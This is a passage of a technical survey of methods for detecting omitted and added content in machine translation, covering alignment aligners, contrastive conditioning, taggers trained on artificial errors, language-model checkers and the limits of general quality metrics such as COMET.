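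Such faults are common in current evaluation data. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined the WMT evaluations from 2022 to 2024, in which annotators marked errors in the human references as well as in the systems' output. Depending on the language pair, 19% to 87% of reference segments contained at least one error. This range partly reflects how strict the annotators were, since the pairs with the most reference errors also had the most errors in machine output. The references for all nine language pairs contained additions, at a median of 21.7 per 1,000 segments, and annotators rated about half of these additions as major.

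Human references have also lost their lead over machine translation systems. In 2022 and 2023, the human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, it did not rank first in any of the three pairs, so a system could lose points for differing from a reference that was worse than its own translation.

Kim and colleagues also tested the effect of an addition directly. They took 705 English segments with human-corrected German, Chinese and Korean references, appended a neighbouring segment to each reference, and rescored the same translations. The average score on chrF, which compares short sequences of characters, fell by 13 points. They count a fall as correct behaviour because they were testing whether a metric gives higher scores with the sound reference. But a developer who saw only the lower score might conclude that the translations had lost content, when they hadn't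 changed.

Evidence from naturally occurring errors is weaker. For 288 English–German segments, Kim and colleagues scored one error-free human translation against another, which was faulty in 215 cases. The average chrF was 59.9 with a sound reference and 52.2 with a faulty one. But CometKiwi, which doesn't use a reference, also gave lower scores to the segments with faulty references, so those segments may have been harder. The study also reports that chrF's correlation with MQM scores fell from 0.14 to −0.16. It is unclear what this correlation measures, since translations without marked errors should all have the same MQM score.

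A poor reference can be worse than none. *Lost in the Source Language* (2024) tested how well the language models GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 judged 5,488 translations of 343 Chinese segments whose English references had low MQM scores. Having a reference helped the models less than usual, and in some cases they did better with the source alone.

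## Aligning the words of source and translation

A program can avoid faulty reference translations by comparing the translation directly with the source. It links words that correspond in meaning, then treats unlinked source words as possible omissions and unlinked translation words as possible additions. The method depends on accurate links, and words such as "Sie" can cause false alarms even when the links are correct.

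### Flat stretches in a map of both texts

Melamed (1996), in *Automatic Detection of Omissions in Translations*, described ADOMIT, the first published program for finding omissions. It uses no dictionary or grammar. It works from a graph of points where the two texts correspond, which a separate program supplies. The horizontal axis is the position in the source, counted in characters, and the vertical axis is the position in the translation. Because the length of a translation is nearly proportional to that of its source, the line through these points climbs at a nearly constant angle, about 48° if a French translation is 1.1 times as long as its English source. The line runs almost flat where a translator has skipped a paragraph, so ADOMIT flags any stretch whose angle is below a threshold.

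Melamed first tried the method on Canadian parliamentary debates whose sentences researchers had matched by hand. At a threshold of 15°, ADOMIT flagged ten stretches in one half of a text. Four were real omissions, four were mistakes in the hand-made matches, and one was both. The tenth was a passage that appeared twice in the original by accident and only once in the translation. At 20°, it also flagged "Why is the government doing this?", translated as "Pourquoi?" ("Why?"). The English has 33 characters and the French 9, which gives an angle of about 15.3°.

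Such deliberate cuts are seldom longer than a few words, whereas accidental omissions often run to a sentence or more. ADOMIT therefore lists the longest stretches first, so the translator can stop reading when only harmless cases appear. An omission as short as "after landing" would be near the bottom, among the deliberate cuts.

Maps made by a program contain wrong points, and a stray point can break one long flat stretch into several short ones that drop down the list. ADOMIT rejoins the pieces if the line from the start of the first to the end of the last is still flat enough. To test ADOMIT, Melamed deleted 100 passages from a French text, all the length of either a typical sentence (139 characters) or a typical paragraph (553). He assumed that a translator would give up after three, four or five false alarms in a row, and repeated the test ten times. ADOMIT helped such a translator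 find more than 90% of the missing paragraphs and more than half of the missing sentences. The deletions were at least 1,000 characters apart, and the test did not include missing phrases.

### Lists of likely translations

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Untestable Neural Machine Translation*, built a checker for the messaging app WeChat that looks for individual words. It first learns from 16 million sentence pairs which words tend to occur together. If n(s) pairs contain the source word s, n(t) contain the translation word t, and n(s, t) contain both, then:

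relevance(s, t) = n(s, t) / √( n(s) × n(t) )

In a small example with four sentence pairs, "I" and the Chinese "我" occur in the same three, so their relevance is 1. "Have" also occurs in three pairs, but only two of them contain "我", so its relevance to "我" is 0.67. The checker keeps the ten most relevant translations of each source word and reports an omission if none of them occurs anywhere in the translation. It does the same for some phrases.

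In one example, a Chinese message mentioned a red envelope for "your mother", but the translation left her out. The list for "mother" contained "mom", "mum" and "mama", and none of these occurred, so the checker flagged the translation. But the list also contained "my" and "her", presumably because they often accompany "mother". The checker would have missed the same omission if the translation had contained "her".

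Words like "the" and "to" often have no counterpart, so the team ran the checker on its own training pairs to see which words it often flagged. When checking news, the team then ignored any word that had been flagged in more than 15% of the training pairs containing it. For conversation, the threshold was 25%.

To detect repetition, the checker ignores common grammatical words and looks for other words that occur several times close together in the translation. It flags such a word if it occurs more times than there are source words that could produce it. This rule would flag "Flugzeug" in translation C but nothing in translation B, where no word is repeated.

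The team labelled 1,000 translations by hand and compared the checker with two simpler versions. One took its word lists from the alignment program fast_align, and the other from an ordinary dictionary. The table gives precision and recall for omissions.

| Texts | Translations with an omission | WeChat checker | fast_align | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese news | 27% | 0.51 / 0.69 | 0.35 / 0.85 | 0.28 / 1.00 |
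| Chinese–English news | 16% | 0.43 / 0.65 | 0.18 / 1.00 | 0.16 / 1.00 |
| English–Chinese conversation | 14% | 0.52 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.79 | 0.15 / 1.00 |
| Chinese–English conversation | 12% | 0.30 / 0.49 | 0.14 / 0.73 | 0.12 / 0.97 |

The dictionary's precision almost equals the share of faulty translations, which means it flagged nearly every sentence. The WeChat checker was much more selective, but at least 48% of its alarms were false and it missed between 31% and 60% of the faulty translations. For repetition, its precision ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 and its recall from 0.75 to 1.00. These figures are rough because only 18 of the 1,000 translations contained a repetition.

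The checker processed about 12 million different translation requests a day. In the six months after its introduction, the share of English–Chinese translations with a reported omission or repetition fell from 18.6% to 4.1%. If these percentages come from the checker itself, they include its false alarms and leave out the errors it missed.

### Training on annotated words

Another way to handle words that need no translation is to learn from human judgements. Lei, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisit Automatic Error Detection for Wrong and Missing Translation*, had two professional translators label the Chinese words in 15,000 machine-translated sentences as correct, wrong or missing, with separate labels for specialist terms and names. About 2.3% of the words were missing. The translators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.804, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.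 They had first practised on five sets of 100 sentences and discussed their disagreements.

The team's program, AlignDet, tries to align each source word with a counterpart in the translation and in a reference translation. If only the reference has a counterpart, the word is probably missing from the translation. If neither has one, the word probably needs no translation. If both have one, a second alignment program checks whether the two counterparts mean the same thing. A small neural network combines this evidence with other information, such as the word's part of speech and frequency, to choose the label.

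On 560 separate sentences, AlignDet's F1 was 0.40 for ordinary missing words and 0.43 for missing terms. With little more than the raw links, F1 was 0.26 and 0.33, so training helped. Removing the reference lowered AlignDet's scores only slightly, to 0.36 and 0.38, but it lowered F1 for wrong words from 0.21 to 0.08.

AlignDet labelled 293 ordinary words as missing, but 106 of them had correct translations. In one of these false alarms, the program failed to link a Chinese word to its loose translation, "those". A failed link also caused AlignDet to miss a real omission. The program didn't link a Chinese word to "in charge" in the reference, so AlignDet treated the word as one that needs no translation.

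### Similarity between word vectors

Newer aligners use a multilingual neural network, called an encoder, instead of word lists. The encoder turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. Words with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions, even across languages. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated.

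Vamvas and Sennrich (2023), in *Towards Unsupervised Recognition of Token-level Semantic Differences in Related Documents*, turn these similarities into a suspicion score for each word. If h(sᵢ) is the vector of source word i and h(tⱼ) that of translation word j, the score is:

suspicion(sᵢ) = 1 − maxⱼ cos( h(sᵢ), h(tⱼ) )

A word with a close match anywhere in the other text scores near 0. Scoring the translation words against the source in the same way identifies suspected additions. The next table applies the formula to translation A, with made-up similarities.

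| | Bitte | verlassen | Sie | das | Flugzeug | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| exit | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| the | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| plane | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| after | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| landing | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

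With a threshold of 0.4, the program correctly flags "after" and "landing", but "landing" only just exceeds the threshold because its meaning is related to that of "Flugzeug". In the other direction, the best match for "Sie" is "Please", at 0.35, so "Sie" gets a suspicion score of 0.65 and the program wrongly reports it as an addition. The score also can't detect repetition, because both copies of "Flugzeug" in translation C match "plane".

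Some aligners use the same table to make definite links. SimAlign, in its simplest form, links two words only if each is the other's best match. "Landing" matches "Flugzeug" best, but "Flugzeug" matches "plane" best, so "landing" has no link, whatever the threshold.

Vamvas and Sennrich tested the suspicion score on pairs of English sentences in which people had marked differences in meaning. With their best encoder, its rank correlation with the human labels was 0.64. In a harder version, they mixed in pairs with the same meaning, joined sentences into short documents, changed the sentence order and translated one side into another language. The correlation fell to 0.34. On this version, a score based on the effect of deleting a word had a correlation of 0.04, and a score based on how much the second text helped a language model guess a hidden word had a correlation of 0.25.

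### An option for words that match nothing

Many aligners are designed on the assumption that the translation is correct, so they look for the best match for each word even if no good one exists. If a system has translated "cat" as "dog", they will probably link the two. *OTTAWA* (Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2024) describes an aligner that can instead link a word with no counterpart to an artificial "null" word.

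OTTAWA uses optimal transport, a method for moving quantities from one set of places to another while keeping the total of amount times distance as small as possible. To find omissions in translation A, the program gives each of the six English words a weight of 1/6 and must distribute all of it. Each of the five German words can receive at most 1/5, while the null word can receive any amount. The distance from an English word to a German word is 1 minus their similarity. The distance to the null word is the median of all the distances in the table, or slightly more if the geometry of the vectors requires it.

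With the similarities above, the median distance is 0.755. "Please", "exit", "the" and "plane" send all their weight to their German counterparts. "After" sends four fifths of its weight to the null word, because most German words are no closer than the median or can't take any more weight. "Landing" sends three fifths of its weight there. These figures ignore a smoothing term that OTTAWA adds to the calculation. The program repeats the calculation from German to English and keeps only the links that appear in both directions.

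The omission score is the share of unlinked source words plus the total weight sent to the null word. Here it is 2/6 + 7/30, or 0.57. The published formula counts linked words in the share, which appears to be a mistake because the accompanying text describes unlinked ones. A similar score for the translation measures added content.

Huang and colleagues tested OTTAWA on HalOmi, a benchmark of omissions and hallucinations in 18 language pairs. The table gives the average ROC AUC for aligners that used the same word vectors.

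| Aligner | Omission | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| SimAlign | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Standard optimal transport | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| OTTAWA | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The null option therefore helped with hallucinations but not with omissions. Huang and colleagues point out that many omissions in the benchmark occur because the translation stops too early. The words that are present link correctly, so even an ordinary aligner leaves the untranslated source words unlinked. OTTAWA was weaker at locating errors, with a word-level ROC AUC of 0.71 for omissions. A method that uses the translation network's internal computations reached 0.78, but users of commercial systems usually can't access those computations.

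### From sentences to documents

Longer texts make alignment harder, because each word has more chances of a false match. *OmniAlign* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) reports that most earlier word aligners get much worse as texts grow and can't handle more than 512 tokens. OmniAlign accepts longer texts and can link whole sentences, which is more useful than linking words for finding passages missing from books.

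Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2026), in *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints*, keep the ordinary similarity table but limit where matches can occur. Their program, CTFAlign, works from coarse blocks to single tokens:

1. It divides the table into a grid of two by two blocks and averages the similarities in each block.
2. It aligns the blocks as if they were words, and keeps the aligned blocks and up to eight neighbouring blocks on every side.
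3. It restores any block whose row and column are both otherwise empty, in case an earlier step missed a match.
4. It sets all other similarities to zero, halves the block size and repeats the procedure until each block is a single token.

The program keeps eight neighbours on every side of an aligned block, so it can't exclude anything until the grid is more than eight blocks wide. Once blocks are two tokens wide, a word can match only words within about 16 tokens of an aligned block. A missing paragraph leaves empty rows but no empty columns, so step 3 restores nothing there, and the paragraph's words should get the maximum suspicion of 1 except near the kept blocks.

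Wastl and colleagues tested this on 2024 WMT translations in which professional translators had marked omissions and additions. The table gives the token-level ROC AUC of the suspicion score with and without the narrowing.

| | Omissions, without | Omissions, with | Additions, without | Additions, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, segments | 0.856 | 0.869 | 0.877 | 0.882 |
| English–German, documents | 0.831 | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.863 |
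| Japanese–Chinese, segments | 0.758 | 0.801 | 0.769 | 0.779 |
| Japanese–Chinese, documents | 0.733 | 0.788 | 0.763 | 0.771 |

For omissions, the narrowing almost removed the disadvantage of working on whole English–German documents. The gains for additions were smaller. Omissions made up only 0.2% and 1.1% of the characters in the two language pairs, so even with a ROC AUC of 0.87, most flags on single words would be false alarms. If 1% of words were omitted, and a threshold caught 80% of them but wrongly flagged 20% of the others, only about 4% of the flagged words would be real omissions.

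The gain was similar on *SwissGov-RSD* (2025), a set of Swiss government documents in which people labelled differences between the language versions. Correlation with the human labels rose from 0.29 to 0.33 for English–German, which is still low.

Wastl and colleagues also asked a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, to list the links itself, after showing it one example. They measured the alignment error rate, which is 0 if the links agree fully with human ones and 1 if none do. Across six language pairs, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.63 for single sentences and from 0.94 to 1.00 for whole documents. They tested only one small model with one prompt, and the model had to number every word in both texts, so larger models or other prompts might do better.

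### Idioms, grammar and repeated names

Idioms cause false alarms because a good translation often replaces the whole expression. *Do GPTs Produce Less Literal Translations?* (Raunak, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "He survived by the skin of his teeth". A conventional neural system translated it into French word for word, while GPT-3 wrote "Il a survécu de justesse" ("He only just survived"). The GPT-3 translation is better, but it leaves "skin" unlinked. In 5,712 English sentences with idioms, a GPT-3 model left 18.1% of source words unlinked and Microsoft Translator left 13.7%. Comparing the systems by unlinked words would have favoured Microsoft Translator, although the GPT-3 model had the higher quality estimation score, 23.7 against 21.5.

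Human translations can be at a similar disadvantage. To prepare their training data, Wu and colleagues ranked translations by the share of source words linked to words in the translation, and a large part of the human translations came last.

Single grammatical words such as "Sie" are easier to exclude, because they usually stand alone. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026) report an addition only if at least two consecutive translation words have no link to the source. They tested this on 197 English–Italian translations by language models, 22 of which contained a small, plausible addition. The program found 17 of the 22 but also raised 59 false alarms, so its precision was 22%. The five it missed were one-word additions, such as "breathtaking" in a description of a sea view. Lowering the limit to one word caused too many false alarms.

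Some of the false alarms came from a single English word that needs several in Italian, such as "get", translated as "avranno a disposizione" ("will have at their disposal"). In another case, "keeping our fingers crossed" became "we keep our fingers crossed and hope", and Vasileva and Sim were unsure whether "and hope" was an addition. In newer translations, the program also flagged "New South Wales" for "NSW". Helpful explanations like this accounted for only 3 of the 59 false alarms in the main test, so most came from faulty links and ordinary differences in wording.

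The basic suspicion score looks for a match anywhere in the text, so changes in word order don't affect it. They do affect methods that assume both texts follow the same order. Wastl and colleagues tried a simpler alternative to CTFAlign that favours matches at the same relative position in both documents. For English–Japanese, with one of the encoders, it raised the alignment error rate from 0.60 to at least 0.73. With such methods, a correct translation in a different order can look like an omission in one place and an addition in another. But a method that ignores order can miss a change in meaning, as in Vamvas and Sennrich's example of "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", where every word has a match.

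Repeated names usually hide errors. If a translation drops one of several sentences about Berlin, the name in the dropped sentence still matches "Berlin" elsewhere in the translation. Wastl and colleagues found many false links of this kind between repeated names, conjunctions, prepositions and punctuation marks. Repeated names can also cause false alarms in aligners that link two words only if each is the other's best match. If the first "Berlin" in the source best matches the third in the translation, but that one best matches the third in the source, the first stays unlinked although its translation is present.

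Alignment also misses errors when text is left untranslated, because words copied from the source match it almost perfectly. Wu and colleagues therefore discarded top-ranked translations that shared too many word sequences with the source.

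## Deleting parts of the text and training detectors on artificial errors

Alignment programs try to match each word with a counterpart, so a single false match can hide an omission. Vamvas and Sennrich's detector, contrastive conditioning, uses their deletion test instead of word alignment. They compared it with a network trained to recognise artificial errors.

### Contrastive conditioning

The method needs a translation network, but not the one that wrote the translation. Vamvas and Sennrich used mBART50, a public network that covers 50 languages. For translation A, "Bitte verlassen Sie das Flugzeug", the program works as follows:

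1. A parser produces the grammatical tree of the source, "Please exit the plane after landing". The complete branches with a content word are "Please", "the plane" and "after landing". "Exit" is not a candidate because the other phrases depend on it.
2. The program deletes one candidate at a time, which gives three shortened sources.
3. The network scores the same German translation against the full source and against each shortened one.
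4. The program flags a phrase as omitted if its deletion raised the score.

The score is the average log-probability per word:

score(Y | X) = (1 / |Y|) × Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | X, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The next table continues the earlier example, in which the five German words contribute −1.0 and the full stop has a probability of 0.3. All the numbers are made up.

| Source given to the network | Deleted phrase | Score of translation A |
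|---|---|---|
| Please exit the plane after landing | none | −0.37 |
| Exit the plane after landing | Please | −0.81 |
| Please exit after landing | the plane | −0.60 |
| Please exit the plane | after landing | −0.18 |

Deleting "Please" from the source makes "Bitte" unlikely, so the score falls. Deleting "after landing" raises the probability of a full stop after "Flugzeug" to 0.9, so the score rises and the program reports "after landing" as omitted.

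The translation is the same in every row, so the bias towards short output does not affect the comparison. The method may even catch an omission that the network learned from its training pairs. For example, if the full stop already has a probability of 0.9 with the full source, the translation looks normal by itself, but if deleting "after landing" raises it to 0.97, the score still improves slightly.

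The program finds additions by swapping the languages. A German–English network computes the probability of the English source given the full German translation, and again given shortened versions of it. With translation B, the English sentence should become more probable when "durch die hintere Tür" is deleted. The program could instead score the shortened translations given the source, but Vamvas and Sennrich warn that a deletion can make a translation less fluent, which would also lower its score.

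The method relies on the network giving sensible probabilities even though the shortened texts are sometimes ungrammatical. It also needs about 30 scores per English–German sentence. Checking a 40-token source and its translation in both directions took 365 milliseconds, compared with 25 milliseconds for the trained network and 861 milliseconds for translating the source.

### Making artificial errors

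The other approach is to train a tagger, a network that labels each word as correct or faulty. Training it takes many examples, and omissions and additions marked by humans are scarce, so researchers create artificial ones.

Vamvas and Sennrich deleted random phrases from source sentences and had a system translate both the full and the shortened versions. They kept a pair only if the longer translation was the shorter one with words added. Exchanging the translations then produces both types of error:

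| Source | Translation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| But they haven't played against a team like us. | Aber sie haben nicht gespielt. | omission |
| But they haven't played. | Aber sie haben nicht gegen ein Team wie uns gespielt. | addition |

Pairing each source with its own translation gives error-free examples. The faulty translations read well because each is a normal translation of some sentence. ACES, a test set for quality metrics, reuses this method to create errors.

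Earlier methods edited one of the texts. In *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020) removed words from human translations and had BART, a network trained to restore damaged text, fill the gaps. BART did this without the source, so it had to invent content. A program then compared the result with the original translation and labelled the changed words as faulty. A tagger trained on such data can find additions, but the team did not annotate omissions. The paper's definition of hallucination also covers wrong words, such as "Jerry" where the source has "Mike".

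The team tested the tagger on 250 Chinese–English segments, mostly from patents, that two systems had translated. On single words, the tagger's F1 was 0.66 for the first system and 0.42 for the second, compared with 0.29 and 0.10 for a word aligner. The tagger's scores are high partly because the errors were common. Three annotators had marked 18% of the first system's words and 11% of the second's as unsupported, so flagging every word would have given F1 scores of 0.31 and 0.20, which are higher than the aligner's.

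In *Quality Estimation without Human-labeled Data*, Tuan, El-Kishky and colleagues (2021) created artificial errors in two ways. They had a translation system translate each source and labelled every difference from the human translation as an error. They also deleted, replaced and inserted words in the human translations, using a neural network to choose the new words. Volunteers who compared the results found that the system's omissions read naturally, while the deletions in the edited translations were cruder, such as "new restaurants" for "New York restaurants", and the insertions looked random.

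A combination of taggers trained on these data did about as well as one tagger trained on 7,000 human-corrected translations. On English–German words, both had a Matthews correlation of 0.399, where 1 means perfect labels and 0 means guessing. The artificial data had an advantage, however, because half of them came from the system that produced the test translations. Comparison with a single human translation, which penalises paraphrases, marked 38% of the English–German system's words as wrong, while comparison with the human corrections marked 28%. The test covered errors of every kind, so it does not show how well the taggers found omissions.

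Gupta, Juneja and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to human translations in *Detecting over/under-translation errors for determining adequacy in human translations*. They took film and television subtitles and edited only the English source. Adding words to the source made the translation look incomplete. For example, "for a while" became "for a good while", so the French subtitle appeared to omit "good". Deleting words made the translation appear to add content, as when removing "take" and the name "Espada" left "Please care of until this war is over". The edits often broke the English, so a classifier could learn to recognise some artificial errors without looking at the translation.

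### Results on real translations

Vamvas and Sennrich first tested both detectors on artificial errors held out from the training data. For English–German, the tagger had an F1 of 95.3% on omissions and 98.4% on additions, compared with 88.9% and 82.9% for contrastive conditioning. The tagger's lead was larger for Chinese–English.

They then used real translations from 2020 with the MQM annotations of Freitag and colleagues. An alarm counted as correct if any of the three annotators had marked an error of the same type anywhere in the segment. The table gives precision, recall and F1 in percent, and the last column shows the F1 of a program that flags every segment.

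| | Contrastive conditioning | Trained tagger | F1 if every segment is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German omissions | 22.3 / 18.8 / 20.4 | 40.3 / 6.1 / 10.6 | 18.2 |
| Chinese–English omissions | 25.8 / 62.0 / 36.5 | 49.6 / 9.4 / 15.9 | 30.1 |
| English–German additions | 4.0 / 15.0 / 6.3 | 6.9 / 2.9 / 4.0 | 6.5 |
| Chinese–English additions | 1.7 / 40.6 / 3.4 | 4.3 / 4.7 / 4.5 | 3.3 |

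Contrastive conditioning has a higher F1 on omissions than the tagger in both language pairs because its recall is higher, but it is only a little better than flagging everything. The tagger raised far fewer alarms, and 40% to 50% of them were correct. An editor with time to check only a few segments might therefore prefer the tagger, although it would miss more than 90% of the omissions.

Neither detector was useful for detecting additions. In Chinese–English, contrastive conditioning flagged about 40% of all segments and found 41% of the additions, about as many as random flagging would find.

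The tagger's F1 on English–German omissions fell from 95.3% on artificial errors to 10.6% on real ones. Vamvas and Sennrich conclude that it did not generalise well, and the way they made the artificial errors suggests why. Every artificial omission is a complete phrase, and the rest of the sentence is as close to the source as the system could make it. Real omissions can be smaller and often occur next to wrong words or loose phrasing. The filter also discarded every sentence in which the deletion changed the wording or word order elsewhere, which left the clearest cases. High precision with very low recall would fit a tagger that recognises only the few real omissions that resemble its training examples.

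The training data cannot explain the whole drop, because contrastive conditioning was not trained on artificial errors and its F1 still fell from 88.9% on artificial errors to 20.4% on real ones. Real errors must be harder to detect, or the human annotations must be less complete than the labels on artificial errors, or both.

Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) avoided artificial errors when they built the HalOmi benchmark, because findings on artificial errors might not hold for natural ones. They used NLLB-200, a multilingual system that rarely makes such errors on clean text, so they also had it translate noisy text, such as comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, and favoured translations that existing detectors rated as suspicious. This made errors more frequent than in ordinary use. At least 17% of the translations in every language direction contain an omission, so a detector's precision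 would be higher on HalOmi than in practice.

### The arithmetic of rare errors

Suppose a share r of segments contains an error, and a detector flags a share t of those segments and a share f of the sound ones. Then:

precision = r × t / ( r × t + (1 − r) × f )

As in the earlier example, if one segment in 100 has an addition and a detector catches 80% of additions but wrongly flags 10% of sound segments, only about 7% of its alarms are correct. Catching every addition would raise this only to 9%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 14%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than 0.8% of sound segments.

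How much more often a detector flags faulty segments than sound ones therefore matters more than recall alone. On English–German omissions, contrastive conditioning flagged 18.8% of faulty segments and about 7.3% of sound ones, a ratio of 2.6, while the tagger flagged 6.1% and about 1%, a ratio of 6. On additions, contrastive conditioning flagged 15% of faulty segments and 12.5% of sound ones, so a flag was very weak evidence of an error.

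In Gupta and colleagues' study, three translators checked 40,000 subtitle pairs in eight languages, and the team kept the 30,942 on which all three agreed. Only 939 of these (3%) contained an error, so a program that never flagged an error would have been 97% accurate. The best classifier was 89.3% accurate. It caught between 15% and 36% of the errors, depending on the language, although the team had aimed for high recall. The published figures imply that it caught about 230 errors and raised about 2,600 false alarms, a precision of about 8%.

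This test was also easier than real use because it excluded pairs on which the translators disagreed. Such disagreements are likely with subtitles. Gupta and colleagues note that a translation equivalent to "Green tree in park" can be acceptable for "There is a green tree in the park", because subtitles must be short.

### Errors that the annotators overlooked

These precision figures assume that the human annotators found every error. If they overlooked some, a correct alarm counts as false.

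Vamvas and Sennrich tested this with two language experts for each language pair. Each expert saw about 700 randomly chosen alarms with the suspicious words highlighted and decided whether those words were badly translated. In English–German, 36.3% of the highlighted source phrases were true omissions, and another 3.1% had some other translation error. Precision against the original annotations was only 22.3%, even though that test was more lenient and counted an alarm as correct if there was an omission anywhere in the segment. The original annotators had therefore probably overlooked many omissions.

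The higher figure may be somewhat inflated, since people sometimes accept a program's false alarms and agreement among the experts was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.54). The Chinese–English figure fell instead, from 25.8% under the lenient test to 13.8% when only highlighted phrases that were true omissions counted. The lenient test had evidently counted many alarms as correct because the segment contained an omission elsewhere.

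Errors that the original annotators overlooked do not explain the low precision on additions. The experts confirmed only 2.3% of the highlighted additions in English–German and 1.2% in Chinese–English, which is lower than the precision against the original annotations. In the example with one addition per 100 segments, half of the alarms would be correct only if 11 segments in 100 really had an addition, which would mean the annotators had missed ten out of every eleven.

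### More realistic training data

Since 2025, researchers have tried to make training errors more like real ones. In *Alleviating Distribution Shift in Synthetic Data for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, Geng, Lai and colleagues (2025) point out that artificial translations differ from what systems really write, and that automatic labels differ from what people mark. They had one translation network reword a human translation, keeping the parts to which it gave a high enough probability. A second network judged how serious each change was, because a network tends to be overconfident about its own output. A program then extended each error to a whole phrase, since people usually mark phrases.

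The resulting detector, when trained only on artificial errors, had an F1 on marked stretches of text of 20.2% for English–German and 23.7% for Chinese–English. Further training on human annotations raised these scores to 25.9% and 27.7%. The scores cover all error types, and the method is of little help with omissions because the labels apply only to words in the translation.

Language models can also create the artificial errors. *XQ-MEval* (2026), a data set for testing translation metrics, prompts a model to delete a phrase with "important information". But Freitag and colleagues' annotators rated few English–German omissions as major, so a detector that does well on deletions of important information may still miss most real omissions.

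The AI company Cohere used real machine translation errors instead of artificial ones. *North Small Translate* (2026) reports that training on human labels alone was only marginally better than the baseline, possibly because the annotators were inconsistent, so Cohere had a strong language model mark the errors. The trained detector can only be as good at finding omissions as the examples this model provides.

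### Language models as detectors

A language model can also check a translation directly. In *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, Wang, Arnoult and Kamran (2026) asked GPT-4o to mark errors in Chinese–English translations. The model marked no omissions until the team added an example of one to the prompt. Across all error types, however, it marked 3.3 errors per segment, while people had marked 1.6. The team then asked it to rate each error's severity from 1 to 5 and discarded those rated 1 or 2. This roughly halved the number of errors and slightly improved the correlation with human scores. Such a filter could also discard minor omissions, but the study did not measure this.

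Almaghout and colleagues report results separately for omissions and additions. Besides the WMT data, they used web texts of several paragraphs in 70 language pairs, and two professional annotators marked each translation independently. The table gives the F1 under the same matching rule as for the 2023 WMT data.

| Compared with a human annotator | Omissions | Additions |
|---|---|---|
| Another human annotator | 0.24 | 0.18 |
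| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

As on the WMT data, Gemini came closest to the human annotators on omissions. Two of the other models had an F1 near zero. These figures are not comparable with the 20.4% for contrastive conditioning, which only had to find the right segment. The models gave the wrong position for at least 80% of the stretches of text they marked. The team corrected this by searching for the marked words and taking the first match, which can be the wrong one if a phrase occurs twice.

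None of the four was among the strongest models of 2026, and the team turned reasoning off for two of them and kept it low for a third. Thellmann and colleagues tested a stronger model, GPT-5.2, on translated test questions. Its F1 for marking error spans, measured against professional annotators, was 0.55, compared with 0.28 for the learned metric xCOMET and 0.15 for GPT-4o-mini. These scores combine all error types, and the study's matching rule may give no credit for omissions, so they show progress in finding errors but not necessarily omissions.

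Outside translation, language models are also poor at noticing missing text. *AbsenceBench* (2025), which tests whether models can detect what has been left out of a document, found that the task became harder when less was missing. Models that reason before answering often wrote reasoning three times as long as the document. Performance improved substantially when the researchers put a placeholder wherever text was missing. They suggest that attention handles gaps poorly because a gap contains no word for it to weight.

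*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes the same weakness in models that check medical notes written by AI. A panel that reviewed the suspected errors confirmed 32.2% of the reported wrong doses but only 6.1% of the reported omissions. Placeholders don't help here, because knowing where to put them requires having already found the omission. An automatic search for a better prompt produced one that makes the model list what the note should contain and check each item. Contrastive conditioning similarly checks a translation by going through the source phrase by phrase, and a prompt could require a language model to do the same.

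## Whether general quality metrics notice these errors

A developer who runs no separate detector for omissions and additions relies on a general quality metric to catch them. How reliably a high score indicates that nothing is missing depends on how the metric computes it.

### From three texts to one number

COMET, which Rei, Stewart and colleagues introduced in 2020, works as follows in its original form:

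1. A multilingual encoder turns every word of the source, the translation and the reference into a vector.
2. The program averages the word vectors of each text, which gives one vector for the source (s), one for the translation (h) and one for the reference (r).
3. It joins these vectors and several comparisons between them into one long list of numbers: x = [h; r; h ⊙ s; h ⊙ r; |h − s|; |h − r|]. The sign ⊙ means multiplying two vectors position by position.
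4. A small neural network turns x into a single score.

Training adjusts the networks so that their scores match human ratings as closely as possible. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, point out that most of the available ratings come from direct assessment, in which annotators give each segment a number from 0 to 100. A version for quality estimation does not use the reference translation.

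Google's MetricX is based on mT5, a multilingual language model, and takes the texts together as one input instead of reducing each to a vector. Its versions since 2023 predict a score on the MQM scale, where 0 is best and 25 is worst.

Other metrics identify individual errors. xCOMET gives an overall score and labels each word of the translation as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error. MaTESe, an entry in WMT's 2022 metrics task, marks minor and major errors and computes its score from them with the MQM weights. Both mark text in the translation, so they cannot mark the missing "after landing" in translation A. A language model can name the omission. GEMBA-MQM, which Kocmi and Federmann introduced in 2023, prompts GPT-4 to list errors with their severities and MQM types, which include omission.

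The case against trusting a good overall score rests on three claims:

1. One number mixes all types of error, so it can't show whether any of them is an omission.
2. A translation that lacks a phrase stays close in meaning to the complete one, so its score hardly falls.
3. The human ratings used for training contain few omissions, so the metric has little chance to learn how much they matter.

### How far the score falls

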